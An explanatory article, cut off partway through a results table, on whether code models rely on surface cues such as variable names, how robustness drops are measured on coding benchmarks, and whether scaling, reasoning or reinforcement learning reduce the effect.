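# The generalisation gap in code models: reliance on surface cues and what scaling does to it

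## What the gap is and how it is measured

Code models are language models that write, explain and repair computer programs. They learn from large collections of existing code and text, and researchers grade them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. A model's score often falls when someone changes only the names, the layout or the wording of a task. How far it falls, why, and whether bigger models escape the problem are matters of dispute. One line of Python is enough to show what the dispute is about:

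```python
len, print = print, len
```

In Python, `len` returns the length of an object and `print` displays it. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names, so that afterwards `print` returns a length and `len` displays. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, placed swaps of this kind above the start of a function and measured which of two endings a language model assigned a higher probability. If the function should print the length of `x`, the correct ending after the swap is `len(print(x))`. The ending a Python programmer would normally write, `print(len(x))`, now crashes, because `len(x)` displays `x` and returns `None`, which has no length. The models of the time strongly preferred the familiar ending.

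The name `print` is a surface cue here, meaning a feature of the code or prompt that often goes with the right answer but does not determine it. Identifiers (the names a programmer gives to variables, functions and classes), comments, layout and the stock phrases of a task description can all be surface cues. Using them is reasonable. Human readers also rely on names, which are nearly always right in ordinary code.

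To measure how much a model relies on surface cues, researchers need to change the cues without changing what the program does. They can do this with a semantics-preserving transformation, which is a rewrite that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a variable everywhere it occurs. Adding the swap line alone breaks the function below it, so the transformation must also exchange the names in the function's body to preserve its behaviour.

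Machine learning textbooks use "generalisation gap" in a different sense, to mean the difference between a model's error on its training examples and its error on fresh examples from the same source. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) measured error on fresh examples for Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, by setting aside some of the Python files they had collected from the code-sharing site GitHub. The loss on those files, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, fell in proportion to N^−0.13, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Each doubling in size therefore cut the loss by about 9%. But `print` does the same thing in the set-aside files as in the training files, so a model that relied on the name alone would predict both well, and its textbook gap would be close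 to zero.

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's score on familiar benchmark tasks and its performance on altered tasks, new problems or real work. Some of these comparisons isolate the gap better than others. An altered task keeps the solution of the original, so a fall in score is hard to attribute to difficulty, though some rewrites make the code longer and harder to follow. A new problem may be harder than the familiar ones. Real work differs from a benchmark in size, in how clearly the task is stated, and in who judges the result.

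### Three claims

The statement that "scaling does not remove" the gap combines three claims that each need separate evidence: that models rely on surface cues, that larger models rely on them as much as smaller ones do, and that this reliance explains why models do worse on real software work than on benchmarks.

The claims that code models rely on surface cues, that this reliance explains their failures on real work, and that scale does not reduce it are logically separate, except that the reliance must exist to explain anything. Suppose that a small model loses twenty points when someone renames the variables, and that a model a hundred times larger from the same family loses none. Some models then rely on surface cues, but scale removes the reliance. If every model in the family instead lost half a point, large models would rely on names as much as small ones, but so slightly that it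 would be misleading to say that any of them "rely on surface cues". Misleading names could also cause most failures on real work today, even if the effect shrinks with every larger model. Reliance on surface cues would then explain those failures, but it would be wrong to claim that scale does not help.

The claim about real work is the hardest to establish, because many other factors could explain a shortfall there. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed patches that had already passed a benchmark's automatic tests and judged whether they would accept them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) A maintainer can reject a working patch because it is untidy or ignores the project's conventions. Such rejections show a real shortfall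 between the benchmark and the job, but misleading names need not have caused it.

### What the standard benchmarks ask of a model

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues introduced with Codex, consists of 164 short Python problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many existing ones. The model gets the first line of a function and a plain-English description, and writes the rest. The answer counts only if it passes every unit test, of which there are 7.7 per problem on average. With so few tests, some wrong programs pass. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more, in a version known as HumanEval+, scores for a single attempt fell by as much as 19.3%. The names and comments in the problems had not changed, so stricter grading can also produce a gap.

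*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a model can reason about existing code rather than write it. The benchmark has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, generated by a language model and selected so that a good programmer could work through each in about a minute without notes. In the main task, output prediction, the model is given a function and an input and must state what the function returns. In a second task, the model is given an output and must find an input that produces it. To score an answer, a program runs the function and checks that it returns the stated output for the stated input. Each function and input has a single correct output that renaming cannot change, so CRUXEval is well suited to experiments that rewrite the code.

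*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses contamination, the presence of benchmark problems, solutions or close variants in a model's training data. Contamination can lead to memorisation, where a model reproduces or relies on specific training examples instead of working the problem out. The benchmark collects problems from programming contests, records the date of each, and scores a model only on those that appeared after the model's training data ends. The model writes solutions, repairs a failed attempt using the error message, and predicts outputs, either from the code or from the problem description alone. Written solutions have to pass tests the model has not seen, about 17 per problem. The date filter excludes problems that were in the training data, but the model may still have trained on an older contest problem that closely resembles a new one.

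SWE-bench Verified tests models on whole projects rather than single functions. It contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on GitHub, which OpenAI selected after 93 developers had screened 1,699 candidates for unclear wording and unfair tests. The model works as an agent through a scaffold, the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the agent sees the report and the project but not the tests. Its patch has to pass tests that failed before the fix, which show that the problem is gone, and tests that passed before it, which show that nothing else broke. The resolve rate is the share of an agent's runs whose patch passes all of these tests. It depends on the scaffold as well as the model. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection from the same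 source, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. OpenAI has since stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

SWE-bench Pro keeps SWE-bench's format and scoring but uses larger tasks. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, assembled 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and dropped trivial edits, so the reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. They made 731 tasks public and kept 858 private as a check on overfitting. The other 276 come from startups' private code, and only their results are published. People also rewrote the task descriptions and, where it mattered, listed the function and class names that the hidden tests expect, since a correct patch that used other names would fail. Even so, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in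 coding evaluations*, the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public set in eight months, and about 30% of its tasks are broken, many because the tests demand details the description never mentions. OpenAI has withdrawn its February 2026 recommendation of the benchmark.

A gain on one of these benchmarks need not carry over to another. Meta added step-by-step records of Python programs running to the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) reports that the model's output prediction on CRUXEval rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, while its score on SWE-bench Verified went from 18.6% to 18.4%. This is one small model, and Meta was not varying surface cues, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a weakness in reading short functions is what holds an agent back in a large project.

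### From pass@1 to a robustness drop

The usual score on the benchmarks that call for short answers is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. It is the simplest case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate that chance for one problem, Chen and colleagues drew n attempts (they used 200), counted the c correct ones, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

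The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n. The benchmark score is the average over problems. Some researchers simplify this by generating one answer per problem with the randomness switched off, as in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

A robustness drop is the score on altered tasks minus the score on the originals, in percentage points. In a hypothetical test with five tasks, a model attempts each task 20 times as written and 20 times with the variables renamed.

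| Task | Original, solved out of 20 | Renamed, solved out of 20 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 18 | 17 | −5 |
| C | 12 | 4 | −40 |
| D | 6 | 7 | +5 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 56% | 48% | −8 |

The robustness drop is 8 points, or 14% of the original score, and papers do not always make clear which of the two measures they mean. The test is paired. It compares each renamed task with its own original, so differences in difficulty between tasks, such as A and E, cancel out. Task E contributes no information because the model never solves the original, so its score cannot fall. Almost the whole drop comes from task C. The changes in B and D are one run each and are probably due to chance.

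Two hundred runs are not enough to tell whether the −8 is due to chance. If the five tasks are fixed and only the runs vary, a rough 95% interval extends from −17 to +1, which includes zero.

Papers differ in the sign they give the gap. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, subtract in the order given here, so a loss is negative. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, subtract in the opposite order, so a loss is positive. Spiess and colleagues also use a stricter measure when they vary a program's inputs: the share of programs for which the model predicts every output correctly. A model can predict most outputs correctly and still be inconsistent on nearly half the programs.

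### What a fair comparison needs

The rewrite must not change what the program does. Mahmud and colleagues require the new program to return the same value or raise the same error as the old one on every possible input, and to have the same effects on the outside world. Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs meet that standard, although for consistent renaming, reading the code is usually enough. In practice, researchers check by running the code. Spiess and colleagues ran each rewritten function on its original input and compared the results. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 kinds of rewrite throughout three real projects and ran the projects' own tests, nearly 43,000 in all, and no outcome changed. As they note, this is not a proof, because a test suite covers only part of what a program can do.

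The comparison also needs repeated runs, because the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. One pass on the original and one failure on the rewrite therefore show nothing. In the 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a pass@1 score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. Switching off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words did not remove the variation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and a gain of 1 point about 36. Many of the disputed drops are this small. For short questions, pairing matters more than repetition. Gu and colleagues found that on CRUXEval the choice of problems added about 1.5 points of noise, while the model's own variation added only about 0.2.

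Rewrites bring in some chance of their own, because one random rewrite may be harder than the next. Mahmud and colleagues worked out how best to spend a fixed number R of runs on altered versions of a task. If each version gets K runs, the variance of the estimated score is

$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

where σ² is the spread in difficulty between versions and ν the agent's average run-to-run noise on any one of them. The variance is smallest at K = 1, so they gave each task 20 different rewrites with one run apiece, against 20 runs on the original. Even so, on a single task only a swing of roughly 25 points stands out from chance, and firm conclusions have to come from averages over many tasks.

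### What counts as scale

Scale means the size of a model, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it. These tend to grow together, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues use "model size" to cover both parameters and data. Inverse scaling means that performance gets worse as models grow.

Test-time compute, the computation a model uses when answering, affects scores separately from model size. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts each and the tests to pick out a success. GPT-4's score on CRUXEval output prediction rose from 63% to 81% when Gu and colleagues had it write out its steps first. Both gains came without changing the model. Anyone who compared a small model answering at once with a large one reasoning at length would mistake the effect of the extra reasoning for an effect of size.

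The kind of training also has to stay separate from scale. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automatic signal, such as passing the tests, rewards the successes. This changes what the model learns to do, and researchers can aim it at the skill under test, but it also uses training compute and so is easily counted as scale. *CodeReasoner* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve code reasoning and then measures the result on the prediction tasks of CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. Reasoning models, which learn to write out a long chain of working before they answer, raise the same difficulty. Spiess and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored 12.48% on CRUXEval, and a version of the same size with added reasoning training that scored 38.45%.

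A clean test of scale therefore compares models of several sizes from one family, with the same kind of training and the same reasoning budget at inference. Successive flagship models rarely allow this comparison, because their makers change size, training and reasoning budget together. Spiess and colleagues could not find out how many parameters GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro has, so nobody can attribute a difference between them to size.

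## Why a model trained on text would rely on surface cues

In the longest phase of its training, a language model receives the beginning of a document, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a symbol or a fragment of either), and adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This phase does not involve running the code in the documents, so the name `print` affects the model's predictions to the extent that it helps predict the next token, and in ordinary code it helps a great deal.

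### Ordinary code is predictable

A programming language allows endless variety, yet most of what programmers write in it is simple and repetitive. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, measured how repetitive. They used n-gram models, which estimate the next token from the few tokens before it by counting how often each sequence occurs in a collection. Their score was the cross-entropy, the average surprise per token:

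$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(a_i \mid a_1 \dots a_{i-1})$$

A cross-entropy of 8 bits represents the same uncertainty as choosing among 256 equally likely tokens, and 2 bits the same as choosing among four. English text had a cross-entropy just under 8 bits, while some of the Java code, with comments removed, was under 2.

Java's rigid grammar does not fully explain why it is more predictable than English. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one Java project and tested it on nine others. It always predicted them worse than it predicted unseen parts of its own project, although the grammar was the same throughout, so some of the regularity must lie in each project's vocabulary and habits. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) also found Java more repetitive than English after accounting for grammar. Researchers call the general idea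 the naturalness hypothesis. As *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) states it, software is a form of human communication, and its statistical regularities are similar enough to those of natural language for tools to exploit them.

*On the Generation, Structure, and Semantics of Grammar Patterns* (2020) cites an estimate that identifiers account for about 70% of the characters in a body of code. *When Names Disappear* (2025) describes code as having two channels: the program's constructs, which determine its behaviour, and its names, which convey what the programmer meant it to do. The two usually agree, and each helps to predict the other. *DIRE* (2019) reports that statistical models can suggest descriptive names for an unfamiliar program's variables from the way the code uses them. *DeepBugs* (2018) used names to find bugs, such as a call in the Angular.js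 library with its two arguments in the wrong order. The function expected a callback first, but the programmer had put the argument called `fn` second.

Unusual code is more likely to be wrong. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined 8,296 bug fixes from ten projects and found that language models assigned faulty code a lower probability than normal code, and that fixing the bugs removed much of the difference. A model that favours common continuations will therefore usually favour correct code.

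Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), who test models on renamed code, point out that the words in an identifier can improve a prediction even where renaming it would not change the program's behaviour. They ask whether a model gives the name too much weight when the code contradicts it. They do not think that a good reader should ignore names, and they note that misleading patterns give human programmers false first impressions too.

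### Shortcuts

Image recognition has the same problem. A network trained on photographs of cows on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls the kind of rule such a network learns a shortcut. Unlike a rule that fits only the training examples, a shortcut also works on new examples from the same source, but it fails when the source changes, while the intended rule still works. In the paper's demonstration, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the training images and moons in the other two corners. The network classified new images with the same layout correctly but did no better than guessing when the shapes swapped places, because it had learned their positions.

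"`print` displays its argument" is a shortcut in this sense. It holds in both training and held-out files but fails below the swap line. More data of the same kind may not help. Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, since cows graze on grass and more photographs mostly show more cows on grass.

Their evidence comes largely from image classifiers, which are only loosely comparable to language models. A classifier has to produce one label, so it can ignore everything in the picture that the label does not require. A language model has to predict every token in a file, including many that depend on what the earlier lines did, so training puts more pressure on it to learn what a classifier could ignore.

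### Probable and improbable answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that concerns language models directly. It infers how a model should behave from what it was trained to do, which is to predict the next word ("autoregression"). A system trained to predict internet text should be more accurate on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. It should also be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks with only one right answer, where probability ought not to matter.

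In one of eleven tasks, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Both models did far better with a shift of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers, than with a shift of 2, which is no harder but about 60 times rarer in internet text. Accuracy was also higher when the answer was more probable. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right when the answer was probable and 53% when it was improbable.

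McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that the models cannot do the hard ones. Models tend to stick to learned patterns when the context changes. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, survey work that attributes this tendency to next-word prediction, as well as work that attributes it to the attention mechanism, the part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to draw on.

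### The conflict in log-odds

McCoy and colleagues derive the effect of probable answers from Bayes' rule, and the same reasoning applies to the `len` and `print` swap. Let *C* be the correct ending, `len(print(x))`, and *U* the usual one, `print(len(x))`. Let *s* be the swap line and *f* the rest of the function. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(C\mid s,f)}{P(U\mid s,f)} = \ln\frac{P(C\mid f)}{P(U\mid f)} + \ln\frac{P(s\mid C,f)}{P(s\mid U,f)}$$

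The left side is positive when the model prefers the correct ending. The first term on the right is the prior, which compares how common the two endings are, ignoring the swap line. It is heavily negative because almost nobody writes `len(print(x))`. The last term is the evidence, which measures how much more often a swap line appears above code with the correct ending than above code with the usual one. It is positive, but it has to outweigh the prior for the model to prefer the correct ending.

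The numbers below are invented. They are in nats, the unit that results from natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Model | Prior | Evidence from the swap line | Sum | Probability of the correct ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −8 | +4 | −4 | 1.8% |
| Medium | −12 | +5 | −7 | 0.09% |
| Large | −14 | +9 | −5 | 0.7% |
| Perfect predictor | −15 | +18 | +3 | 95% |

Both estimates move closer to the perfect predictor's with each row. Yet the medium model does worse on the swap than the small one, because it has learned more about how strong the convention is than about what the exception means. The large model does better than the medium one but still prefers the ending that crashes. Steady improvement at predicting text is therefore compatible with inverse scaling, no change, or a late recovery. Which of these occurs depends on how fast the two estimates improve relative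 to each other, which Bayes' rule does not determine.

McCoy and colleagues use the formula to describe the problem the model has to solve. They do not assume that the model computes a prior and a likelihood separately.

Even the last row depends on the assumption that people who write a swap line nearly always write the following code to match. If many of the swap lines in the training data came from jokes, or from lessons that go on to demonstrate the crash, a perfect predictor of text would favour the crashing ending, even though that code is incorrect.

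### How little the average loss depends on exceptions

Training minimises the average loss, which is the cross-entropy measured on the training text. Suppose that one token in a million stands where the surface cues conflict with the meaning, and that the model's error costs 10 nats each time, which means that it gave the true token a probability of about 1 in 22,000. (These numbers are invented too.) Correcting every one of those errors would lower the average loss by

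$$10^{-6} \times 10 = 0.00001 \text{ nats per token}$$

If loss fell with size as it did for the Codex models and stood at 1 nat per token, making a model about 0.008% larger would reduce loss by the same 0.00001 nats. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss even if one handles every conflict correctly and the other handles none. A model can reach a low average loss without being invariant, that is, without giving the same answer whatever the names are.

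This argument is sound, but it shows only that a low loss doesn't guarantee invariance, not that training will fail to produce it. The calculation also includes only the benefit of resolving the conflicts themselves. If the ability that resolves them were also useful elsewhere, training would favour it much more strongly.

### Reasons to expect scale to help

Exceptions are a small share of the data, but there can still be many of them. If one token in a million were an exception, a training set of ten trillion tokens would contain ten million, and a larger model has more room to store uncommon patterns. Each exception also has a strong effect when it occurs, because the correction a token causes, measured at the model's score for that token, is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token predicted with 99% confidence produces a correction of 0.01, while a badly mispredicted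 one produces a correction of almost 1. It remains uncertain whether the model learns a general rule from these cases or a long list of particular ones. Larger models also memorise more, and a model that had memorised the common swaps could still fail on a new one.

A stronger reason is that keeping track of what a program is doing lowers the loss on ordinary code. If a function turns `data` from a string into a list, the calls that follow depend on the new value, but the name stays the same. A model that tracked what each name currently refers to would predict those calls better, and it could then use the same ability on the swap line.

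*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) showed that next-token prediction can lead a model to track program state. Jin and Rinard trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language whose commands move a robot around a grid. Each program followed a specification made up of five pairs of starting and finishing grids, and the text never showed the positions in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new specifications. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read properties of the robot's state from the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes at each token). The best probe recovered the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle with an average accuracy of 82.3%.

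A probe can learn to work out what commands mean itself instead of reading their meaning from the model's hidden states. A control experiment tested for this by training new probes on altered meanings for the same commands. If the hidden states held only a record of the commands, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones, but they did worse. The course of training is also relevant to the loss argument, because behaviour can change abruptly without a matching jump in how well the model predicts text. In the last quarter of training, the share of correct programs the model wrote rose from 25% to over 90%, while its predictions of the reference programs in the test set kept improving at their earlier pace.

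The Karel programs had no loops, variables or names chosen by a programmer. With no easier cue in the text, a model could do well only by tracking the robot. The experiment refutes the idea that a text predictor can learn only surface patterns, but it does not show what a model learns when names almost always indicate the right answer.

Reinforcement learning changes the incentive more directly. When the reward comes from running the program against tests, `print(len(x))` after a line that swaps `len` and `print` crashes and gets no reward, however probable it is as text. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that switching from minimising prediction error to maximising reward may be a key reason for the gains of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, though OpenAI has not published the details of its training.

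Rewards have two limits. First, a model has to produce the right answer occasionally before a reward can reinforce it. In the invented table, the large model would have a 74% chance of producing the correct ending at least once in 200 attempts, and the medium model only a 17% chance. Second, the training tasks have to include misleading names. If every name is accurate, a program written by following the names also passes the tests, so the shortcut gets the full reward.

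McCoy and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on an early version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The difference between common and rare tasks nearly vanished on the original tests but returned on harder ones. The model still did better when the correct answer was more probable. Its accuracy on the letter-shifting task ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, a spread about as wide as GPT-4's. None of these tasks involved code, and o1 is several generations old. Still, the results suggest that training on rewards raises accuracy on improbable answers without making probability irrelevant.

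### What interpretability studies find inside the models

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal computation as well as its answers. Three studies from 2026 provide evidence on whether code models represent what a program does or rely on the names in it.

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev et al., 2026) looked for variable roles, a classification from the psychology of programming, in five models of 2 to 12 billion parameters. A "gatherer", for example, accumulates values, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far. The researchers trained probes on the models to distinguish a variable with a given role from a similar one without it. The probes did better than classifiers that used only the variable's name or the text of the preceding code. When the researchers gave the variables neutral names, the probes' AUROC (the chance of scoring a variable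 with the role above one without it) fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, to about 0.88. So most of the information did not come from the variable's own name, though the other names and the comments stayed in place.

The same probes were worse at detecting changes in behaviour. Vasson and colleagues edited programs so that the variable lost its role but the code looked much the same. The probes usually scored the edited version lower than the original, but they still classified 68–71% of the edited variables as having the role. It is also unclear whether the models use this information. Altering the corresponding internal signals while a model wrote code often broke the program, and it produced working code with the intended change of role no more reliably than random alterations did. Size made little visible difference, though the five models also come from different families. Before the renaming,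 their averages all lay between 0.906 and 0.913.

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python functions, each in versions whose names and comments either matched or contradicted the code. In one contradictory version, the word "odd" appeared where the code tested for even numbers. Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were 39.7 percentage points less accurate at predicting the output when the wording contradicted the code, and many of their wrong answers were the ones the wording implied. The researchers had kept only functions that misled at least one of the models, so the size of the drop cannot be generalised to ordinary code.

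To find where the misleading word had its effect, they used activation patching. They ran a model on both versions, copied the hidden state at one token and one layer from one run into the other, and checked whether the preferred answer changed. Copying the state of the changed word in an early layer switched the answer almost completely, and so did copying the state of the last token in a late layer. Both results are expected, because the first is nearly the same as swapping the prompts and the second is nearly the same as swapping the answers. But around layers 10 and 11, a very small number of other tokens carried about half of the effect, which shows that the misleading word had changed how the model represented the code itself. In one example, the token was the `0` in the code's test for even numbers.

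Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, removed helpful names by giving 16 models short programs with random identifiers and one-digit answers. At every layer, they tested whether a probe could read the correct answer and whether the model's remaining layers could decode it without access to the code. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the 28-layer model they studied most closely, the probe could read the answer about 11 layers before the model could decode it. Sometimes the model could decode the correct answer but later lost it, which happened in 47.5% of cases on programs with four arithmetic steps. Putting the earlier hidden state back at a later layer restored the correct answer in nearly half of such failures, averaged over the types of program tested.

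They also compared loops with the same steps written out one after another. The correct answer became readable inside the model at about the same depth in both cases, but the model more often failed to turn it into a usable form when the steps were written out. Because the names were random, the wording cannot have caused this difference. A change in layout can therefore alter the output even when the correct result is present inside the model.

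Small and medium-sized open models can therefore compute a good deal about what a program does without help from names. This information does not always determine the answer, and misleading words can interfere with it before the model answers. None of these experiments covers the largest commercial models, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

### What the arguments predict

If the log-odds account is roughly right, misleading names should do more harm than meaningless ones, because they add weight to the wrong answer rather than only removing a helpful cue. The harm should also shrink when the code itself provides strong evidence. In a control task on inferring types, Shen and colleagues found that names mattered less when the model could work out the answer from nearby code. Writing out each step before answering should also help, because it gives the model's later predictions more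 evidence to draw on. Reinforcement learning should help most when its tasks include misleading names.

Whether the evidence outweighs the prior in a model of a given size depends on quantities that can only be measured by experiment. Theory is also of little use for predicting how models perform in real software work. If conflicts between names and behaviour are so rare that they barely affect the training loss, they are probably too rare to cause many failures in ordinary code. They could explain much of the shortfall on real projects only if those projects contain many more such conflicts than the training data, or if much weaker mismatches, such as a local convention that differs from the common one, are enough to mislead a model.

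## Renaming and rewriting code without changing what it does

ReCode, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues released in 2022, tests whether models still write correct programs after changes to the code and plain-English descriptions in programming problems. Later experiments have tested which kinds of change cause errors, and whether a model's wrong answers match what a misleading name suggests.

The first function below adds up a list of prices. The other three differ from it only in their names.

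```python
# Original
def total_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    return total

# Placeholders
def method1(var1):
    var2 = 0
    for var3 in var1:
        var2 += var3
    return var2

# Terms from an unrelated field
def insulin(glands):
    adrenaline = 0
    for hormone in glands:
        adrenaline += hormone
    return adrenaline

# Misleading
def compute_max(values):
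    largest = 0
    for candidate in values:
        largest += candidate
    return largest
```

Given the list `[3, 5, 4]`, all four functions return 12. Someone who trusted the names in the last one would expect 5. If misleading names do more harm than meaningless ones, as the log-odds account predicts, `compute_max` should cause the most errors.

### What a program is for

*When Names Disappear* used these three kinds of renaming and a fourth, which replaces identifiers with long strings of look-alike characters. The programs came from two benchmarks, ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. ClassEval consists of Python classes with descriptive names, typically about eight characters long. The LiveCodeBench programs are solutions to contest problems, with names typically about two characters long. Four models summarised the code with and without its original names, and GPT-4o graded every summary,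 including its own, from 0 to 100.

| Model | ClassEval classes, original names | Renamed | LiveCodeBench, original names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

The large losses on ClassEval are weak evidence that the models misread the code. GPT-4o recognised one class as the game Minesweeper when it contained names such as `MinesweeperGame`, but without those names it described updates to a grid, line by line, and never mentioned a game. That description is accurate but misses the purpose, which the names had conveyed. In a contest solution, the algorithm usually makes the purpose clear. For example, a function that turns a string into a palindrome by changing as few letters as possible got much the same summary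 whatever its variables were called.

Some measures of summary quality are barely sensitive to what a program does. Shen and colleagues scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording overlaps with a reference description. All eight models they tested scored lower after every kind of renaming. But GPT-3.5 still scored 15.04 when they put all of a program's tokens in random order, compared with 18.75 for the intact program and 14.97 when they only replaced the names with placeholders. A model can evidently get most of its ROUGE-L score by picking up the topic from the words in the code.

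### What a program does

Output prediction is a fairer test because the code alone determines the answer. In a preliminary experiment, *When Names Disappear* found that renaming lowered an unspecified model's accuracy from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. The main experiment tested four models only on programs with many branches, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, with five runs of each. Averaged over the four models, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

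| Renaming | ClassEval (37 programs) | LiveCodeBench (96 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | −3.7 | −7.0 |
| Look-alike characters | −9.3 | −14.1 |
| Terms from an unrelated field | −1.8 | −9.4 |
| Misleading names | −4.0 | −3.2 |

Each of ClassEval's 37 programs is worth 2.7 points, so three of its four figures amount to one or two programs per model. The averages also hide wide differences between models. With look-alike names, Llama 4 Maverick lost 24 points on LiveCodeBench and DeepSeek V3 lost 7.5.

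The look-alike names did the most harm on both benchmarks. That probably has little to do with meaning, since a model can easily confuse variables whose names are nearly identical. Misleading names did less harm than look-alike names in six of the eight comparisons (four models on two benchmarks), and more harm than placeholders in only four. This goes against the prediction that a wrong cue should hurt more than a missing one.

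Names may also help a model recall an answer. *When Names Disappear* tested this by having GPT-4o write new inputs for the programs, chosen so that the correct outputs would differ from the published ones. GPT-4o still gave the published output for 13 LiveCodeBench programs with the original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. The counts for Llama 4 Maverick were 9, 5 and 3. On ClassEval the effect was almost absent. On the original inputs, the recalled outputs would have counted as correct, so some of the fall after renaming may come from losing remembered answers rather than from failing to follow unfamiliar code.

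Spiess and colleagues tested renaming on a larger scale, with 14 models and the short functions of CRUXEval. They collected identifiers from 50 popular Python projects and drew replacements at random, choosing common names more often than rare ones, so the new names looked ordinary but had nothing to do with the function. Every model did worse. The 11 open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, lost between 1.1 and 6.5 percentage points, about 3 on average. Gemini 3 Pro lost less than one point, falling from 99.24% to 98.37%, while GPT-5.2 lost more than 23 points.

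They also rewrote the code without changing the names, by swapping operands and blocks, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, and inserting lines that never run. The results varied more than they had for renaming. Three open models improved slightly or moderately. Two models from NVIDIA's Nemotron series, trained specifically to reason about code, lost about 10 points each, although renaming had lowered their scores by less than 3. A model can therefore be little affected by renaming and still depend on the usual layout of a program. Spiess and colleagues note that their results broadly agree with those of CodeCrash, a 2025 benchmark that also inserts misleading comments.

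Strange names reduced most of these models' accuracy less than long executions did. The 14 models together predicted 58.5% of outputs correctly when a program made at most one decision while running (such as a loop condition or an `if` test), and 33.7% when it made more than 27. This comparison is rougher than the paired one for renaming because the two groups contain different programs, but the 25-point difference is several times what most of the models lost to new names.

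### Why GPT-5.2 lost 23 points

All figures for the three commercial models are percentages of correct predictions. The tests with new inputs and new instructions used 684 of the functions, so the unaltered score appears twice.

| What changed | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.20 | 99.24 | 99.24 |
| Names | 93.88 | 75.75 | 98.37 |
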